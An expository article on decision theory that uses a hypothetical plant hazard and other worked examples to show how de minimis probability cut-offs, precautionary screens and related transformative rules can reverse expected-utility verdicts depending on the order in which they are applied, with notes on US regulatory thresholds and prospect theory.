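# Ignoring small probabilities of catastrophe: how screening rules and their order change expected-utility verdicts

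## Expected utility and the practice of ignoring small probabilities

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. On this account, a decision-maker weighs every possible outcome of an act by its probability, however small, and picks the act with the highest total. Many people and institutions that accept the general idea first set aside very improbable outcomes, or options that could end in catastrophe, and then rank what remains. This first step is a screen, a rule that removes something from a decision problem because of a threshold. A state screen removes only improbable states or outcomes, and an option screen removes only options. Regulators and engineers have used screens for decades, but philosophers still dispute whether a fully rational person would ever use one. The dispute matters most when an enormous loss has a tiny probability, because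 a screen can then reverse the choice.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the decision-maker can do, a state is a way the world might be, and an outcome is what a given act leads to in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook who can crack one more egg into an omelette without knowing whether the egg is fresh. Adding the egg gives a large omelette if it is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Leaving it out gives a small omelette in both states.

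Each state has a probability between 0 and 1, often simply the decision-maker's degree of belief, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the decision-maker values it. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all possible states *s*, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

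The theory then ranks acts by this number. Utility has no natural zero or unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. A utility of 0 is therefore only a reference point on the scale and does not mean "worthless".

### A plant with a rare hazard

Suppose a company can run a plant as it is (A), run it with a safeguard (B) or not run it (C). A hazard is present with probability $10^{-7}$ (one in ten million). The company's choice doesn't affect whether the hazard is present, but the safeguard makes it harmless. A yields a utility of 100 without the hazard and −10 billion with it. In either case, B yields 90, since the safeguard costs something, and C yields 0.

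| Act | No hazard | Hazard ($10^{-7}$) | Expected utility | After a cut-off at $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run as it is | 100 | $-10^{10}$ | about −900 | 100 |
| B: run with safeguard | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C: do not run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the likely state contributes almost exactly 100 and the hazard contributes $10^{-7} \times (-10^{10}) = -1{,}000$, so the sum is about −900. B therefore ranks first, C second and A last.

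With a cut-off at one in a million ($10^{-6}$), the hazard's probability is small enough for the company to treat it as zero and the probability of the other state as one. A, which was the worst act, is now worth 100 and ranks first, so the company saves the 10 it would have spent on the safeguard.

This cut-off is an instance of the de minimis rule, the state screen that treats any probability below a threshold *t* as zero. It is what decision theorists call a transformative decision rule, meaning that it turns one decision problem into another without choosing an act. The rule and the plain expected-utility calculation give different verdicts only when the hazard's probability is between about one in a billion and one in a million. Below that range, A beats B even without the rule, because the expected loss from the hazard is smaller than the loss of 10 from the safeguard. At one in a million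 or above, the rule leaves the hazard in place, so B wins either way.

The two procedures also treat the size of the loss differently. At a probability of $10^{-7}$, expected utility favours the safeguard once the possible loss exceeds about a hundred million. Under the de minimis rule, no loss is large enough to justify the safeguard, because the company multiplies it by zero.

### Where the cut-offs come from

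The proposal to ignore small probabilities is three centuries old. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, was puzzling over a forerunner of the St Petersburg game, in which the possible prize doubles with every throw and the expected winnings are infinite, though nobody sensible would pay much to play. On 20 February 1714 he wrote to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort that it was a mistake to count the remote cases at all. In Richard Pulskamp's translation, *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), the very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when the prize is very great. For the same reason, he thought that a ticket in a lottery with one or two huge prizes and a great many tickets is worth less than the prize money divided by the number of tickets.

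Bernoulli had more trouble putting a number on "very improbable". In 1728 he conceded to the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer that the limit is not exact, since there is no more reason to count a probability of 1/100 as zero than one of 1/99. He then tried to infer the limit from behaviour. If a man would not pay 20 coins to play a version of the game with a coin, he must regard a prize of 32 coins or more as out of the question. Prizes of that size have a combined probability of 1/32, so he treats a probability of 1/32 as zero. When every term with a probability of 1/32 or less is dropped, the game is worth 2 coins. In a 1732 letter to his cousin Daniel, Bernoulli kept the term with a probability of exactly 1/32, which raised the game's value by a quarter, to 2½ coins.

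By the standard of 1/32, the owner of the plant could ignore a 3 per cent chance of disaster. Later proposals were stricter. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in ten thousand, according to the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The older literature used the term "moral impossibility" for the threshold below which an event is too unlikely to matter to a decision. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, surveyed the search for this threshold and ran an experiment on it. The hazard at the plant has a probability of one in ten million, which is below all of these thresholds.

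The philosopher Bradley Monton took up the idea in 2019, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, and named it Nicolausian discounting after Bernoulli. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jordan (1994) and Smith (2014) among its recent defenders. Monton would set very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities involved. His definition, quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, places this step "before maximizing expected utility".

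### One in a million in US regulation

Regulators adopted cut-offs for a different reason. Fiksel (1987), in *De Minimis Risk*, pointed out that the wording of American statutes often makes absolute demands that nobody can realistically meet. An agency that is required to guarantee safety from a chemical but cannot do so needs a level of risk below which it can stop regulating.

The best-known threshold for ignoring a risk is a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007) found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this figure, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used quite different ones.

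| Agency and subject | Level in 2007 | Whose risk |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, carcinogenic air pollutants (Clean Air Act, section 112) | 1 in a million, lifetime | Most exposed person |
| EPA, clean-up of inactive waste sites | 1 in a million, lifetime | Person with "reasonable maximum exposure" |
| FDA, carcinogenic food additives that the law does not ban outright | 1 in a million, lifetime | Consumer at the 90th percentile |
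| OSHA, workplace carcinogens | Substantially below 1 in 1,000, lifetime | Worker exposed for a whole career |
| NRC, sudden deaths from reactor accidents | 1 in 2 million, per year | Average person near the plant |

So even within one government, the cut-off for cancer varied about a thousandfold, depending on whether a person was exposed to the carcinogen in the air or at work. All these figures also concern harm to one person. Applying a cut-off that seems reasonable for one person's cancer to an accident with a loss of ten billion requires a separate argument.

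The EPA still conducts the kind of review that uses the one-in-a-million test. In May 2026 EPA (2026) announced that it had completed a risk review of hazardous waste combustors under section 112(f)(2) of the Clean Air Act and judged that the existing standards protect health with an ample margin of safety. The test may also have influenced a decision outside these reviews. In February 2026 the agency signed *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), which repeals stricter emission limits for coal-fired power plants that it had adopted in 2024, partly because little risk remained from the metals in question, which in its view made the cost of further controls harder to justify. Opponents argued in the *Mercury and Air Toxics Update Repeal Petition for Reconsideration* that the EPA had unlawfully imported section 112(f)'s "one-in-one-million cancer risk test" into a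 separate review of control technology.

EPA may conduct these reviews less often. In another 2026 rule, on the production of polyether polyols (raw materials for plastics), it dropped a second risk review that it had proposed. Truthout's *Trump's EPA Is Questioning Its Own Legal Authority to Regulate Pollutants* reported that the agency is reconsidering whether the law allows it to repeat such reviews. Adler's figures for the FDA, OSHA and the NRC show those agencies' practice only as of 2007.

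### Three jobs for a cut-off

Adler's definition of a de minimis test covers much more than the rule in the plant example. A decision procedure contains such a test if, at some point, the decision-maker must determine whether some outcome's probability is above or below a low threshold, and the answer bears in some way on the choice. By "outcome" Adler means any possible state of affairs, including a person's death but also a flood of a certain height or the truth of a scientific model, both of which are states in the vocabulary above.

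The threshold can also be stated in words instead of as a number. For chemicals that do not cause cancer, regulators often take the highest dose that did no observable harm to animals and divide it by a safety factor, typically 100. They aim for a "reasonable certainty" of no harm without calculating a probability, and Adler counts this as a verbal de minimis test.

A test of this kind can serve one of three purposes. It can decide the outcome by itself, so that the regulator permits a source of risk if the probability of harm is below the threshold and bans it otherwise. It can decide whether further analysis is needed, so that the regulator allows a source below the threshold at once and subjects one above it to a cost-benefit analysis or some other procedure. In Adler's account, Section 112 worked roughly this way, since a risk above one in a million required the EPA to consider a stricter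 standard but did not by itself require the agency to adopt one. Or the test can exclude improbable outcomes from the analysis. For example, an engineer designing a levee against the "100-year flood" finds the water level that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year, designs the levee so that the town will almost certainly stay dry up to that level, and ignores anything higher.

Only the last of these is the de minimis rule as defined above. The three are easy to confuse because, with the plant's figures, they all let the company run the plant as it is. Small changes to the example make their verdicts differ.

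Suppose the safeguard also made the plant more efficient, so that B yielded 110. A regulator who uses the cut-off to decide whether to analyse would still allow A and stop there. An analyst who deletes the hazard inside the calculation would compare 100 with 110 and choose B. Now suppose instead that B yielded 90 again, and that the hazard had a probability of one in a hundred thousand but brought a loss of only 1,000. The expected utility of A would be about 99.99, the best of the three. A regulator who uses only the permit-or-ban test would still forbid A, because the probability is above the cut-off and the test ignores the size of the harm. The other two procedures would lead to the full calculation, and so to A.

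Adler defines the test this broadly to question every version of it, and he concludes that an ideally rational decision-maker would have no need for any of them.

### The probability of a harm and the increase in it

A threshold rule must also specify whether it applies to the simple or the incremental probability of harm. In Adler's example, Jim's chance of cancer is 0.01 if he avoids a toxin and 0.0101 if he is exposed to it. The simple probability of his getting cancer, given exposure, is 0.0101, while the incremental probability, the difference that exposure makes, is 0.0001.

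Regulators usually mean the increment when they speak of one in a million, and it is easy to see why. Jim's background risk is already ten thousand times that figure. If the threshold applied to his total chance of cancer, no substance could ever pass, however harmless. (Adler mentions another way round the problem, which is to take the simple probability that this particular source causes the cancer.)

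In the plant example the two candidates coincide, since the catastrophe cannot happen unless the company runs the plant unprotected. Suppose a second, independent danger next door would bring about the same catastrophe with a probability of one in ten thousand, whatever the company does. If the company runs its own plant as it is, the simple probability of catastrophe is now slightly more than one in ten thousand, well above the cut-off. The increase due to the company's choice is still about one in ten million, well below it. A company that applies the cut-off to the simple probability therefore keeps the catastrophe in its calculation and installs the safeguard, while one that applies it to the increase ignores its own contribution and does not install it. The second danger affects A and B alike, so by expected utility B is still ahead of A by about 990, almost exactly its lead without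 that danger.

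## Rules that rewrite a decision problem, and when their order matters

The company at the plant rewrites its decision problem once, by setting the hazard to zero, and then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Many decision-makers rewrite the problem more than once before comparing options. They combine similar scenarios, drop improbable ones and rule out options they find unacceptable. The order of these steps can change which option they choose, as it does at the plant.

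### Functions from problems to problems

A decision problem $\pi = (\mathcal{A}, S, p, u)$ consists of a set of acts, a set of states, a probability for each state and a utility for each act in each state. A transformative decision rule is a function *f* that maps a decision problem $\pi$ to a decision problem $\pi' = f(\pi)$. The philosopher Martin Peterson worked out a theory of these rules in his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules Foundations and Applications*.

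The decision-maker also needs a rule for choosing an act. Peterson calls this an effective decision rule in *An Introduction to Decision Theory*. It takes a decision problem and gives an act, or several acts if they tie. Two examples are "choose the act with the highest expected utility" and "choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad". A complete procedure is a chain of transformative rules followed by an effective rule. If the company applies *f*, then *g*, and then an effective rule *e*, its choice is $e(g(f(\pi)))$.

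The de minimis rule is one of the examples in Peterson's thesis. It sets probabilities below a threshold to zero, then divides every other probability by $1-m$, where *m* is the total probability removed, so that the probabilities add up to one again. The division does not change the ranking of the acts, because it scales every act's expected utility by the same factor.

Peterson also classed the precautionary principle as a transformative rule. The precautionary screen is a simple version of it that removes any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than a constant *c*. For the plant, *c* is −1 million.

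Three further examples in the thesis come from older decision theory:

- Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's merger of states combines two states if every act has the same outcome in one as in the other. Where the states have probabilities, the merged state gets their sum.
- The principle of insufficient reason is for a decision-maker who has no reason to think one state more probable than another. As Bonanno (2005), in *Logic and the Foundations of the Theory of Games and Decisions*, explains it, such a person should rewrite the problem so that every state has the same probability.
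- Isaac Levi's condition of E-admissibility is for someone who cannot settle on a single probability for each state and works with a whole set of probability assignments. An act stays on the list only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one assignment in the set.

| Rule | Component it changes | Effect at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis rule, cut-off at $10^{-6}$ | Probabilities | The hazard goes from $10^{-7}$ to 0 |
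| Precautionary screen, *c* at −1 million | Acts | A (run as it is) drops out |
| Merger of states | States | None, since A's outcome depends on the hazard |
| Insufficient reason, if the company knew nothing about the hazard | Probabilities | Both states get ½ |
| E-admissibility, if estimates of the hazard ran from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-7}$ | Acts | C (do not run) drops out, since it is never the best act |

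### When two orders give the same result

Peterson's thesis investigates three formal properties of transformative rules, which he calls iterativity, convergence and permutability.

Iterativity concerns applying a rule more than once. Applying the de minimis rule a second time changes nothing, because every state that survived the first application was already at or above the threshold, and rescaling cannot lower its probability. Applying the precautionary screen again also changes nothing.

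Convergence concerns where a longer series of applications leads, and in particular whether the problem eventually stops changing. Suppose the company alternates between merging states and applying the precautionary screen. At first it cannot merge the states, because A yields 100 without the hazard and −10 billion with it. The screen then removes A. The hazard makes no difference to B (run with the safeguard) or C, so the company can now merge the two states. After that, neither rule changes the problem.

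A set of rules is permutable, roughly, if the order in which the decision-maker applies them doesn't matter. For two rules *f* and *g*, the strictest reading is that $f(g(\pi)) = g(f(\pi))$ for every decision problem π. This is often stricter than necessary. If the company merges once and then screens, it ends up with B and C and two states, whereas if it screens first and then merges, it has B and C and one state. These are different decision problems, but they give the same expected utilities and the same choice. Peterson argues in the thesis that, in general, no single representation of a decision problem is strictly better than all the others, so this kind of difference need not worry the company, though a difference in what it ends up doing would be more serious.

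The order of two rules can matter only if one changes something the other depends on, or if both overwrite the same thing. Two precautionary screens with different constants can be applied in either order, since each judges an act by that act's possible outcomes and neither alters those outcomes. Order can matter for merger and insufficient reason, since merging changes the number of states and insufficient reason divides the probability by that number.

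Suppose the company has no idea how likely the hazard is, and that the hazard would merely reduce A's yield from 100 to 75. The company lists three states: a dry year without the hazard, a wet year without it, and the hazard. If it applies the principle of insufficient reason to these three states, each gets a probability of one third, and A is worth about 91.7, more than B's 90. If it first merges the two harmless years, the hazard's probability becomes one half, and A is worth 87.5, less than B.

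In *Rival formalizations of a decision problem*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar example of Peterson's, one reader objected to this way of describing the difficulty, arguing that a decision problem without probabilities is incomplete. Making the states equally probable adds information, and rearranging them before doing so adds different information, so the answers unsurprisingly differ. This is a fair diagnosis of the dry and wet years, but it does not help with the de minimis rule, which discards information from a fully specified problem.

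### Expected utility as a chain of rules

*An argument for the principle of maximizing expected utility* (2002), an early paper by Peterson, breaks expected-utility maximisation itself into a sequence of transformative rules, each of which he regards as normatively reasonable. He argues that if every step is reasonable, the whole principle is too.

The following chain of this kind is an illustration, not Peterson's own list. Suppose the hazard has a probability of ¼ and would reduce A's yield from 100 to 20, while B yields 90 regardless.

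1. Split the state without the hazard into three equally probable ones. There are now four states with a probability of ¼ each, in which A yields 100, 100, 100 and 20.
2. Move utility between equally probable states, so that one gains exactly what another loses. Taking 20 from each of the three good states and adding 60 to the bad one makes A yield 80 in all four.
3. Merge the four states, which no longer differ for either act. A is now worth 80 for certain, and B 90.

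The company can then pick the larger number. A's 80 is its expected utility, $0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 20$, although nobody calculated an expected utility to get it.

Peterson's argument does not rely on the law of large numbers, by which the average result of many repetitions approaches the expected value. This is an advantage for rare catastrophes, because a company may face such a choice only once. The argument also does not assume the independence axiom or the sure-thing principle, which the classic arguments of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage need. Both principles say, roughly, that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. In Allais's paradox, many people's preferences in a pair of lottery choices fit no assignment of utilities. Peterson claims that, because his procedure does not assume these principles, it offers a resolution of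 the paradox that the classic arguments cannot provide.

Much depends on whether the individual steps are easier to accept than the principle they are meant to support. In the illustration, the transfer of utility between states is the doubtful step. Someone who especially fears the worst outcome would not agree that a gain of 60 in that outcome merely offsets three losses of 20 elsewhere. A commenter on *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, another LessWrong post, made a similar complaint about a later set of Peterson's axioms. One of those axioms allows adjustments between equally probable outcomes as long as the act's total utility stays the same. The commenter thought this looked circular, because the point was to prove that such totals are the right measure of an act.

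The post also contrasts Peterson's approach with the standard one. In the standard approach, an agent states its preferences over risky acts, and if they meet certain axioms, it can be described as if it were maximising expected utility, with probabilities and utilities derived from those preferences. Peterson starts with the agent's probabilities and utilities and uses them to generate preferences over acts. A screen needs probabilities before the choice is made, so it fits naturally into Peterson's approach but has no obvious place in the standard one.

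Even in a chain of rules, it matters when the screen is applied. With the plant's original figures, splitting the likely state produces ten million states with a probability of $10^{-7}$ each, and a cut-off at $10^{-6}$ applied at that point would delete all of them. If the company applied the cut-off at the end of the chain instead, the loss would already be included in A's value of about −900, and there would be nothing to delete.

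### A cut-off and a ban on catastrophe

Now suppose the company uses both the de minimis rule, with a cut-off of one in a million, and the precautionary screen, with *c* set at −1 million.

If the company applies the de minimis rule first, the hazard's probability goes from $10^{-7}$ to zero. A then has no chance of an outcome worse than −1 million, so it passes the precautionary screen. The company compares A's value of 100 with the alternatives' 90 and 0, and runs the plant as it is.

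If the company applies the precautionary screen first, the hazard still has a probability of $10^{-7}$, so the screen rules out A. Setting the hazard's probability to zero afterwards doesn't affect B or C, so the company compares 90 with 0 and installs the safeguard.

The same two rules with the same thresholds therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on which rule the company applies first. After either sequence, applying both rules again changes nothing.

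The conflict arises at every probability of the hazard between zero and the cut-off:

| Probability of the hazard | Expected utility alone | De minimis, then precaution | Precaution, then de minimis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero, below about 1 in a billion | A | A | B |
| About 1 in a billion to just under 1 in a million | B | A | B |
| 1 in a million or more | B | B | B |

In the middle row, which includes the plant's actual figure, starting with precaution gives the same verdict as expected utility. This is partly luck, since the precautionary screen would also have removed A if the safeguard had cost far more than the expected loss. In the top row, the screen removes A even though the company then gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of less than 10.

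More generally, the rule the company applies first determines how it treats an improbable catastrophe. If it applies the de minimis rule first, it ignores states below the cut-off, so they cannot trigger the precautionary screen. If it applies the precautionary screen first, it rejects every act with any chance of an outcome worse than *c*, so the de minimis rule can then ignore only improbable outcomes that are no worse than *c*. An instruction to use both rules therefore doesn't settle how to treat improbable catastrophes, the only point on which the rules conflict, unless it also specifies the order.

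### Five scenarios or one hazard

Suppose an engineer looks more closely at the plant and finds that the hazard can arise from the failure of any one of five valves. Suppose also that no two valves ever fail together, that each failure has a probability of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, and that each would cause the same loss of ten billion. The total probability of the hazard is then $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or two in a million.

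Every act has the same outcome whichever valve fails, so Luce and Raiffa's rule allows the company to merge the five states. If it merges them first, the combined hazard is above the cut-off and stays in the calculation. A then has an expected utility of about −19,900, so the company installs the safeguard. If it applies the de minimis rule first, each of the five states is below the cut-off and is dropped. A's expected utility is again 100, so the company runs the plant unprotected.

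Merging by itself does not change the expected utility of A, because five terms of −4,000 add up to the same total as a single term of −20,000. The level of detail matters because the cut-off compares each state's probability with a fixed number, and the engineer can make that probability as small as she likes by dividing the state more finely. Even a hazard with a probability of one in a hundred would drop out of the calculation if someone divided it into a little over ten thousand equally probable scenarios.

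An obvious remedy is to always merge states before applying the cut-off, but this works only if their outcomes are exactly the same. If the five losses differed by a single unit, say ten billion for one valve, ten billion and one for the next and so on, Luce and Raiffa's rule, which merges only identical columns, would no longer apply. The five states would stay separate, the cut-off would delete them all, and the plant would lose its safeguard because of a difference of one part in ten billion. The company would need a coarser rule for grouping states, such as one that pools all the states in which an act leads to a loss of more than a million. It would then have to defend that grouping, which the original rule did not require.

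### Deleting states one at a time

A single rule can also give different results depending on the order in which the decision-maker goes through the states. The effect is easiest to see with larger probabilities.

A farmer can plant wheat or rice. A flood would ruin only the wheat, and a drought would ruin only the rice. The flood and the drought each have a probability of 0.095, and an ordinary year has a probability of 0.81. Each crop gives a utility of 100, or 0 if it is ruined. Both have an expected utility of 90.5, so without a screening rule the farmer has no reason to prefer either.

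Now she ignores any state with a probability below 0.1, but deletes such states one by one and rescales the rest after each deletion. If she looks at the flood first, it is below the cut-off and she deletes it. The total probability left is 0.905, so the drought's rises to

$$\frac{0.095}{0.905} \approx 0.105.$$

The drought's probability is now above the cut-off, so she keeps it in the calculation. Wheat is worth 100 and rice about 89.5, so she plants wheat. If she considers the drought first, she keeps the flood instead and plants rice. In both cases, she plants the crop that is vulnerable to the disaster she happened to consider first.

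The farmer can avoid this by comparing all the original probabilities with the cut-off before she rescales any of them. This removes both disasters at once, and the crops tie at 100. The de minimis rule defined at the start of this section works this way, so her problem comes from applying it piecemeal.

With a tiny threshold the piecemeal method rarely makes any difference. Let *t* be the threshold and *m* the total probability of the states already deleted. Rescaling lifts a state with probability *p* from below the threshold to the threshold or above only if

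$$t(1-m) \le p < t.$$

The farmer's range is 0.0905 to 0.1, which is wide enough to include the second disaster's probability. With a threshold of one in a million, deleting one state makes *m* less than a millionth. The next state would then avoid deletion only if its probability were roughly between 0.999999 and 1 in a million, and nobody can estimate the probability of a rare accident that precisely.

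The deleted states must also be few enough that their total probability is small. Suppose a decision-maker applies a cut-off of one in a million to a lottery with ten million equally likely tickets. If she works down a list one ticket at a time, rescaling the remaining probabilities after each deletion, she will delete the first nine million tickets. Each remaining ticket will then have a probability of one in a million and survive, so she will in effect believe that the winner must be among the last million tickets on her list. Comparing all the tickets with the cut-off at once is no better here, since it deletes every one of them.

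### Must reasonable rules be order-independent?

In 2004 Peterson argued that a set of transformative rules must satisfy several structural conditions to be normatively reasonable, and that these conditions together imply that the rules are permutable. He took this result to support a "non-sequential" theory of framing, the stage at which a decision-maker sets up the problem. On such a theory, there is no uniform order in which everyone should apply the rules, and none is necessary if the rules are permutable.

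The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld found a problem in Peterson's axioms. Peterson and Sven Ove Hansson responded in 2005 with a new characterisation of order-independent rules, which, according to Bonanno, rests on a single axiom. Such a characterisation establishes mathematically which rules are order-independent, but showing that a reasonable person may use only those rules takes a further argument.

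If Peterson's 2004 claim is right, the company at the plant cannot reasonably keep both of its rules as they stand. The choice that the de minimis rule and the precautionary screen lead to depends on which is applied first, so together they must violate at least one of his conditions. But the claim is about sets of rules, and it doesn't show which rule the company should drop. The company would install the safeguard if it dropped the de minimis rule, and would run the plant as it is if it dropped the precautionary screen.

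One way to look for the rule that makes order matter is to check how each rule interacts with others that are harder to give up. Merging states is a good test because it never changes an expected utility. The de minimis rule fails this test, as the five-valve example shows. The precautionary screen passes, at least as far as the choice is concerned, because an act has some chance of catastrophe in the merged scenario if and only if it has some chance of it in at least one of the original five.

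The precautionary screen has its own order problem, however, when combined with E-admissibility, apart from the question of whether the screen is coherent. Suppose the company's estimates of the hazard all lie between one and five in ten billion. A has the highest expected utility under every estimate, so E-admissibility removes B and C. The precautionary screen then removes A, and the company has no options left, not even leaving the plant idle. If the precautionary screen comes first, it removes A, and E-admissibility then selects B.

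The de minimis rule looks weaker than the other rule on this test, since merging states is a more basic operation than Levi's condition and almost nobody would want to give up merging. Defenders of the de minimis rule can repair this fault by comparing the total probability of a catastrophe, however it comes about, with the cut-off. The rule would still conflict with the precautionary screen. At the plant, the total probability is still one in ten million, and the choice between A and B still depends on which rule is applied first.

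The company could also avoid choosing an order by replacing the two rules with one, which removes an act only if its total probability of an outcome worse than −1 million is at least one in a million. At the plant, A would pass this test, but the company would no longer set the hazard to zero, so A would be ranked at its full expected utility of −900 and lose to B. This amounts to keeping a milder precautionary screen and dropping the de minimis rule.

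There is a case for resisting Peterson's requirement altogether, because many reasonable operations depend on order. Rounding two measurements of 0.4 to whole numbers and then adding them gives 0, while adding them first and then rounding gives 1. Accountants still use both operations, but they add first and round last because rounding discards information that affects the sum. The same reason supports merging the five valve failures before applying a cut-off.

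It is much harder to find such a reason for the conflict between the de minimis rule and the precautionary screen. Someone who wants to apply the de minimis rule first will say that a one-in-ten-million possibility is not worth guarding against, while someone who wants to apply the screen first will say that it exists to guard against improbable catastrophes. Each argument for an order is an argument for giving one rule priority over the other. Peterson's requirement stops the company from treating that choice as a procedural detail, but doesn't determine which rule should take priority.

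### The order of editing in prospect theory

Psychologists had noticed decades earlier that order matters in how people actually choose. *Prospect Theory* (1979), by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, divides a decision into an editing phase, in which people simplify the gambles in front of them, and an evaluation phase, in which they pick the edited gamble with the highest value. These phases correspond closely to Peterson's transformative and effective rules, but Kahneman and Tversky meant only to describe behaviour.

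Several of Kahneman and Tversky's editing operations resemble the rules above. In combination, people add up the probabilities of identical outcomes, so that two separate 25 per cent chances of winning 200 become one 50 per cent chance. In simplification, they round off probabilities and amounts, and may discard extremely unlikely outcomes. In cancellation, they ignore what the gambles have in common. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the edited gambles can depend on the order of operations, which may vary with how the choice is presented. Someone who combines the risks from the five valves before discarding any treats them as one serious hazard, but discarding first would remove all five risks.

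An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky shows how much cancellation can matter. They asked 95 people to choose between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, and 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000. They then offered 141 people a two-stage game with a 75 per cent chance of ending after the first stage with nothing. Those who reached the second stage would get either an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 or 3,000 for certain, but they had to choose between the two before the game began. The overall odds are the same as in the first choice, since a quarter of 80 per cent is 20 per cent, but this time 78 per cent chose the 3,000.

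Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people cancelled the first stage, which the two options shared, and compared only what came after it. Cancelling would not have changed the choice of someone who maximises expected utility, because the first stage multiplies the value of both options by one quarter. It changed the participants' choices because they gave special weight to certainty, and the 3,000 looked certain only after they had cancelled the first stage.

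Cancellation can change what a cut-off ignores in much the same way. Suppose disaster can occur at the plant only if a valve sticks, which has a probability of one in a thousand, and that a stuck valve leads to disaster with a probability of one in ten thousand. Suppose also that the safeguard lowers the payoff by 10 units only when the valve sticks, so A and B both yield 100 when it works. If the company first cancels this shared outcome and looks only at the cases with a stuck valve, the disaster has a probability of one in ten thousand, which is far above the cut-off, and B ranks higher. If it applies the cut-off first, the disaster has its overall probability of one in ten million and is ignored, so A ranks higher.

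### Path dependence

In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Natalie Gold and Christian List (2004) offered an explanation of why order can matter in cases like these. They modelled a decision as a series of judgements. The agent considers background propositions and a target proposition, such as "this is the option to choose", one at a time, and earlier judgements constrain later ones. On their account, a framing effect occurs when different presentations lead the agent to consider the propositions in different orders, and those orders lead to different judgements on the target. Order can change the judgement only if the agent's initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent, meaning that the propositions it is inclined to accept have consequences that conflict with its other inclinations.

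The five valves fit this account well. The company is disposed to rule out a failure of each valve, because each has a probability below one in a million, but not the hazard, which has a probability of two in a million. Yet the hazard is just a failure of one of the five valves, so ruling out all five failures rules out the hazard too. Gold and List mention that implicit inconsistency can arise in this way, when an agent does not accept what follows from the things it accepts.

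Their model also suggests that if the company first considered the hazard as a whole and decided that it could not be ruled out, it could still dismiss the first four valves one by one. Its earlier judgements would then commit it to keep the fifth under consideration, although that valve is no more likely to fail than the others. An engineer who worked through the list in reverse would keep the first valve instead.

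## Screening before and after the expected-utility ranking

In most of the examples so far, the company screened first and then compared expected utilities. It could also find the option with the highest expected utility first and then check whether that option is safe enough. For an option screen, the effect of reversing the order depends mainly on whether the test judges each option by itself or compares the options with one another. A state screen has to come before the ranking because it changes the expected utilities that the company ranks, and it is harmless only if the change is too small to alter the choice.

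### Three places for an option screen

A company that wants to use both an option screen and expected utility can combine them in three ways:

- Screening first: it removes every option that fails the test and picks the one with the highest expected utility from the rest.
- Ranking first: it ranks all the options by expected utility, goes down the list and takes the first one that passes.
- Testing only the favourite: it picks the option with the highest expected utility and tests that one alone.

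Suppose the hazard at the plant has a probability of $10^{-10}$. The expected loss from it is then 1, so A (run as it is) now has the highest expected utility, at about 99, compared with 90 for B (run with the safeguard) and 0 for C (do not run). The precautionary screen still rejects A because the catastrophe remains possible.

| Procedure | What happens | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Screening first | A drops out, and B beats C | B |
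| Ranking first | A fails, and B, the next on the list, passes | B |
| Testing only the favourite | A fails | None |

Screening first and ranking first agree here, as they do under expected utility whenever the verdict on each act depends only on that act. The same acts then pass whether the company runs the test before or after ranking. Screening first selects the best of them. Ranking first goes down the list and stops at the first act that passes, which is also the best of them. This works because removing options doesn't change how expected utility ranks the rest. It can change the ranking under some other decision rules, such as minimax regret, which scores an act by how far it falls short of the best available one.

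With a test of this kind, the company can choose whichever order takes less time. If it has twenty designs and each safety test takes a month, it should rank the designs first and test them from the top down, since it can stop as soon as one passes. If the test is quick but working out the consequences of a design is slow, it should screen first and skip the calculation for every design that fails.

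If the company tests only its favourite option and that option fails, it needs a further instruction. If the instruction is to try the next best option, the procedure becomes ranking first. If the instruction is to do nothing, the company ends up with C and gives up 90 without making anyone safer, since B carries no risk of catastrophe either. A regulator who applies the permit-or-ban test that Adler describes to one building plan at a time is in a similar position. Refusing a plan does not select a better one, so the builder has to propose it. The outcome matches ranking first only if the builder offers the next-best design each time.

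### Tests that compare the options with one another

The agreement can break down when an option's verdict depends on what else is available. Suppose the company has three designs for a new plant:

| Design | Expected utility | Probability of catastrophe | Risk as a multiple of Z's |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 500 |
| Y | 9 | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 80 |
| Z | 2 | $10^{-8}$ | 1 |

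The company's test removes any design that is more than ten times as risky as the safest one remaining. If the company applies the test before ranking the designs by expected utility, X and Y are both far too risky compared with Z, so it builds Z, which has an expected utility of 2.

Now suppose the company first shortlists the two designs with the highest expected utility. This removes Z, so Y is the safest design remaining. X is only 6.25 times as risky as Y, so it passes the test and the company builds it. With the same test and the same figures, the company now builds the most dangerous design instead of the safest. If it had shortlisted only X, the test could not have excluded X, because a single remaining option is always the safest one remaining.

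The company can repair this by setting the threshold before anyone shortens the list. If the threshold is fixed at ten times the risk of Z, which is $10^{-7}$, X and Y fail under either order. The result still depends on which designs the company thought of at the start, because X would have won if nobody had proposed Z.

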